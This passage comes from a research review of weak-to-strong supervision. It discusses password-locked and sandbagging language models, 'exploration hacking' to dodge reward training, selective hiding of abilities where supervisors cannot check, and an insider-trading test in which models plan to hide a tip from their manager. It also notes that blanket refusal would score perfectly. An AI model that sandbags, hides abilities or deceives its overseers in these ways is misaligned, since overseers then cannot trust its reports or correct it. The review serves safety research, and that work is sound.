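*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern after RLHF. Evaluators gave more than 80% of a model's answers the top rating, while empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements) all became more common on a test called Marketplace. These results show an increase in misleading language, but not whether evaluators accepted wrong answers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll say that training on user feedback has already produced misleading behavior in commercial systems.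 They question only how large the effect is when paid annotators give the feedback.

The programming experiment, together with the control trained on correct answers, is the best evidence that training for approval can produce errors that supervisors miss even when no one has added an opposing goal. The reward depended on two easy tests, so failing the harder ones didn't lower it. The student had no second objective competing with the supervisor's, so it was cooperative by the usual definition.

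## Strong models that hide an ability before weak training begins

In the main experiment, a second loss pulled the student toward harmful answers while it was learning from its supervisor. A conflicting behavior can also exist before weak supervision begins. For example, a strong model might already be giving worse answers than it could, and training would then have to undo that behavior.

Hidden abilities are hard to study because a model that hides an ability looks much like one that lacks it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding the ability themselves. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contains a password and badly when it doesn't, then tried to recover the good answers without the password. The score with the password measures what the model can do, so it serves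 as a ceiling for the recovered performance.

### How the researchers lock an ability

The lock is ordinary fine-tuning on two kinds of examples. For a set of problems $x$, the training data is

$$\{(x,\ \text{weak answer})\} \;\cup\; \{(\text{password} + x + \text{password},\ \text{strong answer})\}$$

The weak answers came from a much less capable model. For the first three tasks in the table below, the strong answers came from a version of the model that the researchers were locking, and for the fourth they were the correct labels. The default password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the weak examples, the prompt contained a different irrelevant sentence, which taught the model to respond specifically to the real password.

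Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on four main tasks. These include code problems from APPS and MBPP, a critique task in which the model must explain what is wrong with a faulty program, and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model it imitates | Good demonstrations | Number needed to recover most of the ability |
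|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 solutions | often 1 |
| Math | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 solutions | often 1 |
| Code critique | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 explanations | a few, with a large gap remaining |
| MMLU | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | correct answers | a few hundred |

### Recovery with good demonstrations

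On the tasks with long answers, 512 demonstrations worked little better than 4. A single demonstration can have this effect partly because the model trains on it for at least 256 passes. The researchers picked the number of passes with the best test results, which favors the method slightly, but they chose from only three options.

MMLU needed more examples, probably because each one carries little information. The correct letter out of four contains at most two bits, while a full solution shows the model hundreds of tokens of competent work.

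The gap on code critiques has a different cause. Reward training had made the strong version of that model better than the GPT-4 explanations could make it. When the researchers used the strong version's own critiques as demonstrations, the locked model scored very close to what it scores with the password.

Recovery also spread beyond the subject of the demonstrations. The researchers trained locked models on 512 examples from one part of a task, such as algebra, and tested them on the other parts. Transfer was essentially perfect within math and uneven between subjects on MMLU. It mostly persisted even when each subject had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. In a talk on the work, *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs*, Roger (2025) describes a model locked on both code and math. Training on math solutions raised its math score to about 30%, and training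 on code alone raised it to about 28%.

Roger points out that this depends on the model not guessing which subjects developers can demonstrate. If it knew they had good solutions for code but not for math, it could do its best on code and hold back only on math. There would then be no underperformance on code for training to correct. This is another case of the blind-spot problem, because the model withholds an ability only where the supervisor can't demonstrate it.

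Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) built such a selective lock in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. They trained copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to imitate the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One copy underperformed on almost everything unless its password was present. Another underperformed only on computer security challenges, and only when the list of available tools had its usual four-space indentation. Changing the indentation to two spaces restored its ability.

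One correct demonstration of the right task fully restored each of these models. With the broad lock, the improvement also carried over to other tasks. But demonstrations of tasks on which a model was already doing its best did not remove a lock on other tasks. Transfer between tasks therefore seems to require that the same lock cover both, which a developer can't assume about a model whose history is unknown.

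Taylor and colleagues also found that training on a demonstration sometimes improved models with no lock, so an improvement after training does not prove that the model was hiding an ability.

### Demonstrations worse than the hidden ability

A weak supervisor usually can't provide such good demonstrations. In the 2024 study, only the runs that used solutions from Llama-7B resemble weak supervision, because Llama-7B was more capable than the locked models appeared to be but less capable than they really were.

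The locked models ended up outperforming Llama-7B, but they often still scored far lower than they did with the password, and adding more demonstrations didn't close the gap. If we treat the password score as the strong ceiling, PGR in those cases was above 0 but well below 1. Greenblatt and colleagues think the gain over Llama-7B is probably weak-to-strong generalization.

The lock may not cause the whole shortfall, because an unlocked model would also tend to get worse if it trained to reproduce a weaker model's solutions. To measure the lock's effect, researchers would need to train an unlocked copy on the same Llama-7B solutions, and the main comparison doesn't include one.

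Greenblatt and colleagues also looked for the early peak in accuracy that Burns and colleagues had seen. They found it only on math with Llama-7B demonstrations, where it was small. Stopping training early would have recovered little of the hidden ability.

They also built a harder case, a model with two passwords. It gave strong answers with the first password, answers of the weak demonstrator's quality with the second, and very poor answers with neither. This is a rough stand-in for a student that can already perform at exactly its supervisor's level. When trained on the demonstrator's solutions, the model matched their quality faster and more closely than an ordinary locked model did, and the small early gain shrank further. This fits the earlier finding that students outperform their supervisors by less when the supervisors' errors are easy to copy.

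Some of the recovery may have had little to do with the content of the demonstrations. To check this, the researchers trained locked models on answers from the same weak model that the lock had taught them to imitate. This should have changed nothing, but correctness rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Further training can apparently loosen the lock even when the training data contains no better answers. This effect was much smaller than that of good demonstrations, so it doesn't undermine the main result, but it matters more for the Llama-7B runs, where the recovery was smaller.

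Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that their results make this kind of test less conclusive, because a model can learn from weaker demonstrations and still perform well below its full ability.

### Why reward is less reliable than imitation

If developers can't write good solutions but can recognize them, they can reward the model's own good attempts instead. This is a weaker tool against a hidden ability. A demonstration $y$ for a problem $x$ has the loss

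$$-\log P(y \mid x)$$

which is largest when the model considers the demonstrated answer almost impossible. Training therefore raises the probability of an answer that the model would never have given by itself. Reward can only raise the probability of answers that the model has actually tried.

Greenblatt and colleagues mainly used two methods. In each of 50 rounds of expert iteration, the model answered 640 problems once each, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers. If fewer than 64 were correct, they filled the remaining places with randomly chosen wrong answers. In each of 12 rounds of iterated DPO, the model gave two answers to each of 1,100 problems, and the researchers trained it to prefer the better one. Problems on which both answers were wrong contributed nothing to the training.

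A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how much depends on the starting point. If each attempt is correct with probability $p$, the chance of at least one correct answer in $N$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

When $p$ is 1%, the first round of expert iteration should produce about six correct answers, and training on them improves the next round. When $p$ is one in a million, the 32,000 attempts across all 50 rounds have only about a 3% chance of producing even one correct answer.

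Training on reward recovered most of the hidden ability on code and critiques. It did worse on math, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B and so almost never produced a correct solution to reinforce. Roger reports that it worked well when the locked model imitated the larger Pythia-7B. When the researchers locked a model to produce random tokens, training on reward could not recover the ability at all. They also tried PPO but had trouble getting it to work.

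Models trained briefly on a few solutions from the weak Pythia-7B and then switched to training on reward often reached high correctness in fewer steps than models trained on reward alone. The best time to switch was earlier than one would choose from the model's test score, presumably because a model that imitates a weak solver for too long stops trying better solutions.

In most of these runs, the reward depended on whether an answer was correct, which a weak supervisor often can't tell. In one variation on the code task, GPT-3.5-Turbo instead rated how correct each solution looked. The strong model learned faster at first but eventually got worse, because the highest-rated code wasn't always correct. The same problem appeared when people's approval served as the reward, but here training also had to recover a hidden ability.

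A model could keep an ability hidden by exploiting this dependence on its own attempts. In a post that accompanied the paper, Roger and Greenblatt call this exploration hacking. The model gives a behavior such a low probability that it never appears in training, so reward cannot strengthen it. The locked models did not do this strategically. If anything, their abilities were easier to recover, because the researchers had first trained the weak model to imitate strong answers, so its attempts were at least in the right form.

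### Adding noise to the weights

In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025) added random noise to models' weights and measured how their performance changed, which requires neither demonstrations nor reward. Ordinary models got steadily worse as the noise increased. Models that were underperforming sometimes got better, probably because the noise disrupted whatever produced the bad answers before it damaged the ability itself.

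The method recovered the full performance of Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters, in a setting where the model underperformed without being told to. A large improvement is hard to explain as luck, since rounding an ordinary reward model's weights had corrected about as many decisions as it made wrong.

Noise doesn't depend on the supervisor's ability to solve the task, which makes it attractive for weak supervision. Someone still has to notice that the answers have improved, though, which is easy on multiple-choice questions with known answers. But a supervisor with a real blind spot might not be able to tell a better answer from a worse one, so the hidden ability could appear and go unrecognized.

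The evidence from other researchers is also mixed. After their main exercise, Taylor and colleagues tried a related method, adding noise to a model's internal activity. They considered it promising but found no strong evidence that it would have changed the outcome. Roger doubts anyone could be sure the noise was enough to work on a model that was really trying to underperform, and expects the method to help only somewhat.

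### Whether a lock resembles a real objective

The main reason for caution is that a password lock may be unusually easy to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that their models "can hard-code a simple conditional policy", whereas abilities hidden for other reasons might depend on context in much more complicated ways. Taylor and colleagues give a similar warning about models that underperform because of their own reasoning or goals they developed in training.

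A model that actually has a conflicting objective might have a reason to keep an ability hidden. A locked model has learned which answers go with which prompts, but its training gives it no further goal that good answers would interfere with. When a demonstration changes its behavior, it therefore has no goal that would favor changing back.

The researchers also add the lock late, in a short period of fine-tuning after the long pretraining that taught the ability. To test how much this matters, they trained small transformers from scratch on a toy task, applying sequences of simple functions to four digits. Some models learned the task before acquiring the lock, while others trained with the lock from the beginning. Models locked from the beginning needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but the number of demonstrations was still small. Roger says this doesn't make him very pessimistic.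 However, the models had only 18 million parameters, and their lock was still a simple password rule rather than an objective.

*The Elicitation Game* introduces another way to make locks harder to remove, based on circuit-breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal activity on chosen inputs. The right prompts could still bring out the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning could restore it for writing code.

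Another difference is that locked models have seen strong answers in training, so those answers are relatively easy to bring back. A model that was hiding an ability for its own reasons might have to work out the good answer by reasoning, without ever having seen one like it. Roger suggests testing this by taking a model that is good at both math and Welsh and training it to do badly only on math in Welsh. In a similar experiment in the 2024 paper, researchers trained a model to answer math problems well in English and badly in Spanish, with a different notation for the formulas. A few good Spanish solutions restored its ability, although it had seen none during locking. But it had seen many good English solutions, so it did not have to generalize far.

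Roger and Greenblatt note that more capable models generally learn from fewer examples, so a future model with a real objective might instead be easier to correct than these locked models. They are more worried about how the correction generalizes. What the locked models learned from each demonstration often carried over to other subjects in ways that helped the researchers, but the researchers didn't control this. A model with a goal to protect might influence what carries over.

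In one proposed test, a team would play the model's part and retrain it at intervals during the correction. The team would have to keep the model's performance on the training examples realistically good, but could choose how it behaves on all other inputs.

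## Strong models under pressure to deceive, trained by a smaller honest model

Unlike a password lock, which only changes a model's answers, a prompt can give the model a reason to hide something, for example by telling it that its firm will close unless it makes money. Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, tested whether a small model trained to be honest could make larger models more honest under this kind of pressure. In one condition their method, PACT, cut the deception rate from 80% to 3%, but most of that drop came from ordinary honesty training that the larger models had received first.

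### The trading firm

The scenario comes from a 2023 paper by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn. A language model manages a stock portfolio at a fictional firm, WhiteStone. Public analysis recommends holding shares in Linear Group, but a colleague passes on a secret tip that the company is about to merge. The model can buy the shares, which would be insider trading, or not. After a trade, it reports to its manager, Amy, and has to state what information it used. If the model hides the tip in its report, Amy asks whether it knew about the merger beforehand.

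Onyame and colleagues used four sets of instructions. The ethical instructions require honesty and forbid insider trading. The neutral ones only describe the job, the profit-maximizing ones make profit the only measure of success, and the ruthless ones encourage the model to cheat, lie and break laws. According to the paper, no prompt tells a model to trade on the tip or conceal it. But the ruthless instructions come close to that, so a model that lies under them may just be following them.

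The researchers combined each set of instructions with five kinds of pressure. Under existential pressure, the firm might shut down and the model might be deleted. Two other conditions describe a high or a low risk of getting caught. In the last two, the model has already refused to use the tip, either on ethical grounds or for fear of punishment, and must decide again.

Seven open models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Gemma families were tested alone and in teams of three agents. In a team, one agent gathers information, another recommends a strategy, and the third decides and reports to Amy. Each combination was run 100 times, giving 14,000 single-agent runs and 14,000 team runs. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, judged the runs. A human annotator agreed with the judge on every decision in a sample of 700 runs, but all 700 came from models that had not yet been trained for honesty.

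The main outcome is the rate of persistent deception, the percentage of all runs in which the model buys the shares, hides the tip in its report and keeps hiding it when Amy asks. Before any honesty training, the rate was 31% in single-agent runs and 62% in team runs.

Some of the models wrote private reasoning before they answered. In one run, Llama-3.1-70B wrote that it needed to reply to Amy without revealing its use of improper information. This is much closer to strategic deception than the ranking errors in Yang and colleagues' experiment, because the reasoning contains an explicit plan to hide something from someone. The model might still be playing a role that the scenario suggests.

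### How PACT works

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) generated the training examples with Claude Sonnet 3.7 for *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, a study done at Anthropic. Each example begins with instructions to deceive, such as telling a car-repair assistant to play down dangerous faults. In some examples, a user asks whether the model has deceptive goals, and the model admits that it does. In others, the model has already told a driver not to worry about grinding brakes, and it confesses when the driver asks if that advice was honest. None of the examples involve insider trading.

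PACT then has four steps.

1. The researchers fine-tune the smaller model in each family on 10,000 examples, updating all of its weights, and then freeze it. This is the weak supervisor.
2. They fine-tune the student on the same 10,000 examples with LoRA.
3. The student writes its own answers to 9,836 further prompts from the dataset.
4. At each token of those answers, both models give a probability for every possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the supervisor's.

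The supervisor doesn't write answers in step 4 or mark them right or wrong. It provides something like a soft label for every token that the student writes. Let $P_s(v)$ be the student's probability that the next token is $v$, and $P_w(v)$ the supervisor's, given the same prompt and the same answer so far. The loss at that token is the reverse KL divergence:

$$D(P_s \,\|\, P_w) = \sum_{v} P_s(v)\,\log\frac{P_s(v)}{P_w(v)}$$

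The sum covers every token in the vocabulary, and training minimizes its average over all tokens in the student's answers. The divergence is zero only when the two models agree.

The loss also changes if the two models' probabilities are swapped. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, one that begins an honest answer and one that begins a lie. If the supervisor gives the lie a probability of 1% and the student gives it 50%, the loss is 1.61. If the supervisor gives it 50% and the student 1%, the loss is 0.64. The loss therefore penalizes the student more for writing what the supervisor would almost never write than for leaving out something the supervisor might write. *MiniLLM* (2023) describes the result as a student that concentrates on its teacher's most likely outputs and leaves out the rarer ones.

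This suits honesty training, where removing lies matters more than copying the full variety of the supervisor's outputs. But the loss pushes the student away from a true statement just as hard if the supervisor wrongly assigns it a very low probability.

The student trains on its own answers to avoid a problem with training only on fixed ones. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem. A model trained only on fixed answers learns to continue good text. When it writes its own, an early mistake can lead to text unlike anything in its training, and more mistakes follow. In PACT, a student might begin a reply by denying that it has deceptive instructions. The supervisor's probabilities show how an honest model would continue from that point. A fixed honest answer can't show this because it never contains the denial.

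Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, had larger models teach smaller ones to reason and found that training the students on their own answers didn't consistently improve accuracy. With reverse KL, however, students did better when trained on their own answers than on the teacher's, which supports PACT's combination of reverse KL with the student's own answers.

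### What each stage of training changed

The 80% and 3% figures are both for teams under existential pressure that were given ethical instructions. The table gives the rate of persistent deception in that condition and several others.

| Condition | Before training | After honesty fine-tuning | After PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agents, all conditions | 31% | 16% | 6% |
| Teams, all conditions | 62% | 30% | 15% |
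| Teams, existential pressure, ethical | 80% | 12% | 3% |
| Teams, existential pressure, neutral | 87% | 61% | 35% |
| Teams, existential pressure, profit-maximizing | 92% | 68% | 36% |
| Teams, existential pressure, ruthless | 87% | 62% | 37% |

Honesty fine-tuning alone lowered the rate from 80% to 12%, so it accounts for 68 points of the 77-point drop. The instructions in that condition also forbid insider trading. With neutral instructions and the same pressure, more than a third of team runs still ended in persistent deception after PACT.

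The averages are a fairer guide to what PACT adds. Fine-tuning roughly halved persistent deception in teams, and PACT halved it again.

This second drop doesn't seem to come from the extra examples. Onyame and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on all of the roughly 19,800 examples that PACT uses. Under existential pressure, persistent deception in teams fell only from 28% to 26%, compared with 7% after PACT. They ran this control only on Llama-3.1-8B, with another copy of the same model as supervisor, so it doesn't directly test larger students.

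PACT may also work partly by passing on a more thorough version of the same training, because fine-tuning updated all of the supervisor's weights but only the few that LoRA added to the student. The frozen supervisors' deception rates would help check this, but the paper doesn't report them separately.

The gain might also depend less on the supervisor than it appears to. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, Ding and Zhang (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on its own answers to math problems. They replaced the teacher's scores with one fixed penalty on the 20% of tokens the model had considered least likely, and the model improved about as much as with a real teacher. This result may not carry over to honesty, since a lie can be the student's most likely answer. A good control for PACT would use a small supervisor with no honesty training. If deception fell just as far,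 the supervisor's honesty could not be the reason.

### Fewer trades or fewer lies

A team can only lie about an insider trade if it makes one, so persistent deception falls when trading does. For teams under existential pressure with neutral instructions, the share of runs with an insider trade fell from 97% to 80% after fine-tuning and to 55% after PACT. Dividing the persistent deception rates by these shares gives how often teams that traded lied to the end. This fell from about 90% to 76% after fine-tuning and was still 64% after PACT.

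Single agents improved more in this respect. Under existential pressure with ruthless instructions, the share of trading agents that lied to the end fell from about 88% to 59% and then to 39%.

The paper's transcripts include both kinds of improvement. After PACT, one Llama-3.1-70B agent refused to trade and called its instructions unethical. Another bought the shares and then told Amy, before she asked, that it had relied on a confidential tip.

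The refusal closely resembles the training examples, in which models denounce their own instructions. PACT may have made some models quick to refuse in general. The scoring would not reveal this, because a model that refused to do any work would get a perfect score. Researchers could test for it by offering the agents a legal trade under the same pressure.

### Small supervisors and larger students

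Only four of the seven students trained under a smaller model. The other three are the smallest models in their families, and each trained under a fully fine-tuned copy of itself. The table lists the two groups separately and gives their rates of persistent deception before training, after honesty fine-tuning and after PACT.

| Student | Supervisor | Teams | Single agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | same model | 58.8%, 18.9%, 11.9% | 20.7%, 12.2%, 4.3% |
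| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | same model | 54.3%, 10.8%, 11.7% | 22.9%, 7.2%, 6.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | same model | 46.9%, 27.9%, 5.0% | 44.2%, 11.9%, 1.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 83.7%, 51.7%, 30.6% | 37.1%, 30.6%, 15.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 75.8%, 52.3%, 26.9% | 23.5%, 23.8%, 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-Llama-70B | DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 53.4%, 24.1%, 15.2% | 10.3%, 4.8%, 1.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Gemma-3-12B | 62.9%, 26.5%, 3.8% | 58.5%, 18.9%, 1.9% |

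In teams, PACT reduced the average rate from 19.2% to 9.5% for the three models that learned from their own copies, and from 38.7% to 19.1% for the four students larger than their supervisors. Both averages fell by about half, so PACT worked about as well with a smaller supervisor as with one of the student's own size. For single agents, the two groups' averages fell from 10.4% to 4.1% and from 19.5% to 6.7%, respectively.

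Llama-3.3-70B is the clearest case in favor of the small supervisor. Honesty fine-tuning did not help it as a single agent, but its rate fell from 23.8% to 7.0% after PACT.

The main text reports an improvement over fine-tuning in all 14 combinations of model and setting, but the paper's per-model figures show one small rise, from 10.8% to 11.7% for teams of DeepSeek-Llama-8B, which could easily be due to chance. Teams of Llama-3.1-8B also did slightly worse after PACT than after fine-tuning when the risk of getting caught was high (14% versus 12%).

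These results don't show how close the larger students came to their full potential, because the experiment has no strong ceiling and PGR can't be calculated without one. A 70-billion-parameter student trained under a fully fine-tuned copy of itself would be a useful ceiling. Comparing it with the student in the experiment would show how much is lost by using a small supervisor.

*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that imitating a weaker model could also make a student less capable. There is little sign of that in the results from Onyame and colleagues, who gave all seven models three standard tests, covering school math, science questions and general knowledge. Accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point in 11 of the 21 comparisons. The largest drop was 3.19 points in math, for Llama-3.1-8B, which had learned from a copy of itself. The two larger Llama models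 changed by about 0.3 points on the same test. PACT trains only briefly and only on honesty prompts, which probably limits the damage.

### A supervisor without a blind spot

The small models understood the misconduct. In one run before its honesty training, Llama-3.1-8B reasoned that it had to leave the tip out of its report to keep "plausible deniability". Honesty training changed how the supervisor behaved in situations it could already understand.

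The supervisor therefore has no blind spot in this experiment. To create one, researchers could use accounts containing a fraud that a 70-billion-parameter model detects and an 8-billion-parameter model misses. An honest supervisor that missed the fraud might then give a high probability to a false statement about the accounts, and reverse KL would move the student toward that statement.

The training prompts contained orders to deceive, but they also lacked the trading firm's pressures, such as a failing company or a threat of deletion. A student under pressure throughout its training, like those in the main experiment, might learn to be honest only on the kinds of prompts its supervisor scores. PACT hasn't been tested on such a student.

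The subject and the pressure were new to the students, but in many of the training examples, as in Amy's question, a model is asked to admit something it has just concealed. Nothing in the training data resembles the decision to trade in this way, so the drop in trading is better evidence that honesty training carries over to new situations.

An objective that exists only in a prompt may be easier to overcome than one trained into the model. Wang and colleagues tried honesty fine-tuning in five settings and raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%. One setting used a Claude model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The rate in that setting reached only 36%, but Wang and colleagues are unsure how well that model could describe its goal even when answering honestly.

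## What results with cooperative students do and do not show

The evidence that weak supervision can work still comes mainly from cooperative students. It includes a theorem about when such a student must outperform its supervisor, a training method that greatly raised PGR, and many good scores on standard datasets. A conflicting objective weakens all three kinds of evidence in different ways.

### When a student is certain to improve

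Yao and colleagues' inequality limits how much a student's error can differ from its supervisor's, but it does not determine which error is larger. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) gives conditions under which the student can only do better than its supervisor.

Their theorem is about models that predict a number. Let $t(x)$ be the true answer to question $x$, $w(x)$ the weak supervisor's answer and $s(x)$ the student's. Write $d(f,h)$ for the average squared difference between two functions, so that $d(w,t)$ is the supervisor's error. The student can learn any function in some set $V$, and training picks the one closest to the supervisor:

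$$s = \underset{f \in V}{\arg\min}\; d(f, w)$$

If $V$ is convex and contains the truth, then

$$d(s,t) \;\le\; d(w,t) - d(s,w)$$

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the disagreement between the two, which the paper calls the misfit. The set $V$ is convex if every weighted average of two functions in $V$ is also in $V$. This holds, for example, when researchers keep a model's internal features fixed and train only a linear final layer.

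Suppose the student can't tell two questions apart, and the true answer to both is 1. The supervisor answers 1.0 to one and 0.6 to the other, so its average squared error is 0.08. The closest the student can get to the supervisor's answers is 0.8 on both, which gives an average squared disagreement of 0.04. The student's own error is also 0.04, which equals the supervisor's error minus the disagreement. The student does better than its supervisor because it can't reproduce the variation in the supervisor's mistakes.

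The proof is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. Take a small step of size $r$ from the student toward the truth. Both are in $V$ and $V$ is convex, so the new function $s + r(t-s)$ is in $V$ too. Its squared distance from the supervisor is

$$d(s,w) + 2r\,\text{mean}\big[(t-s)(s-w)\big] + r^2\, d(s,t)$$

This can't be smaller than $d(s,w)$, because the student is already the closest function in $V$. For very small $r$ the last term is negligible, so the mean in the middle term has to be zero or positive. The supervisor's error contains the same mean:

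$$d(w,t) = d(s,t) + d(s,w) + 2\,\text{mean}\big[(t-s)(s-w)\big]$$

Dropping the last term, which isn't negative, gives the theorem.

The assumptions are rarely met exactly, but Charikar and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a student that sees limited data and can only approximate the truth. This version adds error terms that shrink as the data grows or the approximation improves. When they trained models to predict properties of molecules, such as solubility, the student's gain over the supervisor was close to its disagreement with the supervisor. This suggested choosing the weak supervisor with the smallest difference between its own error and the student's disagreement with it. That rule picked the best supervisor on two of three molecule datasets.

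Even without a conflict, though, disagreement doesn't always mean improvement. When Charikar and colleagues had the better network supervise the worse one, disagreement measured how much accuracy the student lost. The same happened when they gave both networks very little data for learning features, because the larger network then learned worse features than the smaller one and was no longer the stronger model. The theorem guarantees improvement only because it assumes that the student can represent the true function and that no other objective influences it.

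### Adding a second target

In an appendix, Charikar and colleagues note that under these conditions the student disagrees only "in the correct direction". This is no longer guaranteed when the student has a second objective. The following derivation extends their theorem and is not in their paper.

Suppose the student also trains toward a second target $g(x)$ with weight $\alpha$. It now minimizes $d(f,w) + \alpha\, d(f,g)$, which can be rewritten by completing the square:

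$$d(f,w) + \alpha\, d(f,g) = (1+\alpha)\, d(f,m) + \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\, d(w,g), \qquad m = \frac{w + \alpha g}{1+\alpha}$$

The last term doesn't depend on the student, so training picks the function in $V$ closest to the mixture $m$. The theorem still holds with $m$ in the supervisor's place:

$$d(s,t) \;\le\; d(m,t) - d(s,m)$$

The student is therefore certain to be at least as good as the mixture, but not as good as the supervisor. If the truth is 1, the supervisor answers 0.6, and the second target is 0 with a weight of 0.5, the mixture is 0.6/1.5, or 0.4. A student that matches it has a squared error of 0.36, compared with the supervisor's 0.16. (The explicit conflict in the main experiment also moves a student from 0.6 to 0.4, if it starts on the wrong side.)

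A second target isn't always harmful, because its errors can cancel the supervisor's instead of adding to them. If that target had been 1 instead of 0, the mixture would have been 0.73 and the error only 0.07.

A second target that helps on most questions and harms on a few would be more worrying. Suppose 90% of questions are ordinary ones like the pair above, which the supervisor answers with 1.0 and 0.6, and the other 10% are hard ones, which it always answers with 0.6. The correct answer is always 1. The student can tell ordinary questions from hard ones but can't distinguish the questions within each group. The second target has a weight of 0.5 and equals 1 on ordinary questions and 0 on hard ones.

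| | Weak supervisor | Student without the second target | Student with the second target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to ordinary questions | 1.0 or 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Answer to hard questions | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Error on ordinary questions | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.018 |
| Error on hard questions | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.360 |
| Average error | 0.088 | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| Disagreement with the supervisor | | 0.036 | 0.044 |

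Both students have the same average error and beat their supervisor by 0.036. But the student with the second target is on the wrong side of 0.5 on every hard question, where the supervisor was on the right side. Its disagreement is also higher, so someone who used disagreement to predict improvement would expect a gain of at least 0.044 and conclude that this student was better.

The numbers are contrived, and most objectives wouldn't line up so neatly with a supervisor's blind spot. But the example shows that a student can beat its supervisor on average, as the theorem guarantees for a cooperative student, and still do worse exactly where the supervisor can't check it.

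### The version for classification

Most of the experiments on weak supervision train models to choose between answers, which calls for cross-entropy rather than squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, proved a matching result. If $\ell(p,q)$ is again the cross-entropy for a prediction $p$ and a target $q$, the inequality becomes

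$$\text{mean}\;\ell(s,t) \;\le\; \text{mean}\;\ell(w,t) - \text{mean}\; D(s\,\|\,w)$$

The disagreement here is the reverse KL divergence, the same loss that PACT uses. The theorem applies only if the student minimizes this divergence. Ordinary training on soft labels minimizes the divergence with the two models swapped, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly.

Convexity is also harder to satisfy, because averaging the probabilities from two ordinary linear classifiers usually doesn't give the output of another such classifier. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of $k$ classifiers on top of the strong model, mostly with $k = 100$. This adds an error of order at most $1/\sqrt{k}$.

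With GPT-2 supervising three larger GPT-2 models on four language datasets, larger students disagreed more with their supervisor and had lower test loss. But the gain was consistently smaller than the disagreement. One important reason was that the strong models couldn't learn the true answers exactly, and had a noticeable loss even when trained on correct labels. The gain and the disagreement matched better when the researchers replaced the true answers with the best strong model's predictions. A lower loss also doesn't guarantee higher accuracy.

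They left out HH-RLHF because earlier weak-to-strong results on it were very noisy, and apparently no model did better than guessing. Several studies on helpfulness and harmlessness use that dataset, so the theory remains untested on the kind of data where a conflict would be most interesting.

A second target has much the same effect as before. If the student minimizes $D(s\|w) + \alpha D(s\|g)$, completing the calculation as above gives a mixture that averages log-odds instead of probabilities:

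$$\log\frac{m}{1-m} = \frac{1}{1+\alpha}\left[\log\frac{w}{1-w} + \alpha \log\frac{g}{1-g}\right]$$

If a second target gives the right answer a probability of 0.05, again with a weight of 0.5, a supervisor's label of 0.95 leads to a mixture of about 0.73, which still gives the right answer. A label of 0.60 leads to about 0.33, which gives the wrong one, so the conflict again overturns the answers that the supervisor was unsure of.

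### A method that trusts the student

The theorem describes what happens when the student simply tries to match its labels. Better results have come from methods that encourage it not to. The best-known is the confidence loss, which gave Burns and colleagues their median PGR of nearly 80%. It adds a term that rewards the student for being sure of its own predictions:

$$L_{\text{conf}} = \text{mean}\,\big[(1-\lambda)\,\ell(s, w) + \lambda\,\ell(s, \hat{s})\big]$$

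Here $\hat{s}$ is the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the new term. For the largest students, $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training and then stayed there. The loss is equivalent to training on a single target that combines the supervisor's label with the student's rounded prediction:

$$(1-\lambda)\,w + \lambda\,\hat{s}$$

The method prevents the student from learning its supervisor's mistakes by adding weight to the answer the student already favors. Suppose the supervisor gives the right answer a probability of only 0.3, and the student favors that answer. With $\lambda$ at 0.75, the target is 0.825, so the student keeps its answer and becomes more confident in it.

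The same arithmetic applies when the student is wrong. If the supervisor gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the student favors the wrong one, the target is 0.225. Once $\lambda$ is above 0.5, the student's own prediction determines which side of 0.5 the target is on, whatever the label. The supervisor influences the outcome mainly early in training, while $\lambda$ is still small, and through what the student learns from other examples.

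The confidence loss probably helps with a cooperative student, but it could make the damage worse if the student has a conflicting objective. Suppose an earlier conflict has moved a student's answer to 0.40 on a question labeled 0.60. Once the conflict was gone, ordinary training on that label would move the answer back toward 0.60. The confidence loss instead sets the target at 0.15, which turns a marginal error into one that Osooli and colleagues' measure counts as confident. One of the remedies they suggest, penalizing widely spread confidence, would push in the opposite direction to this loss.

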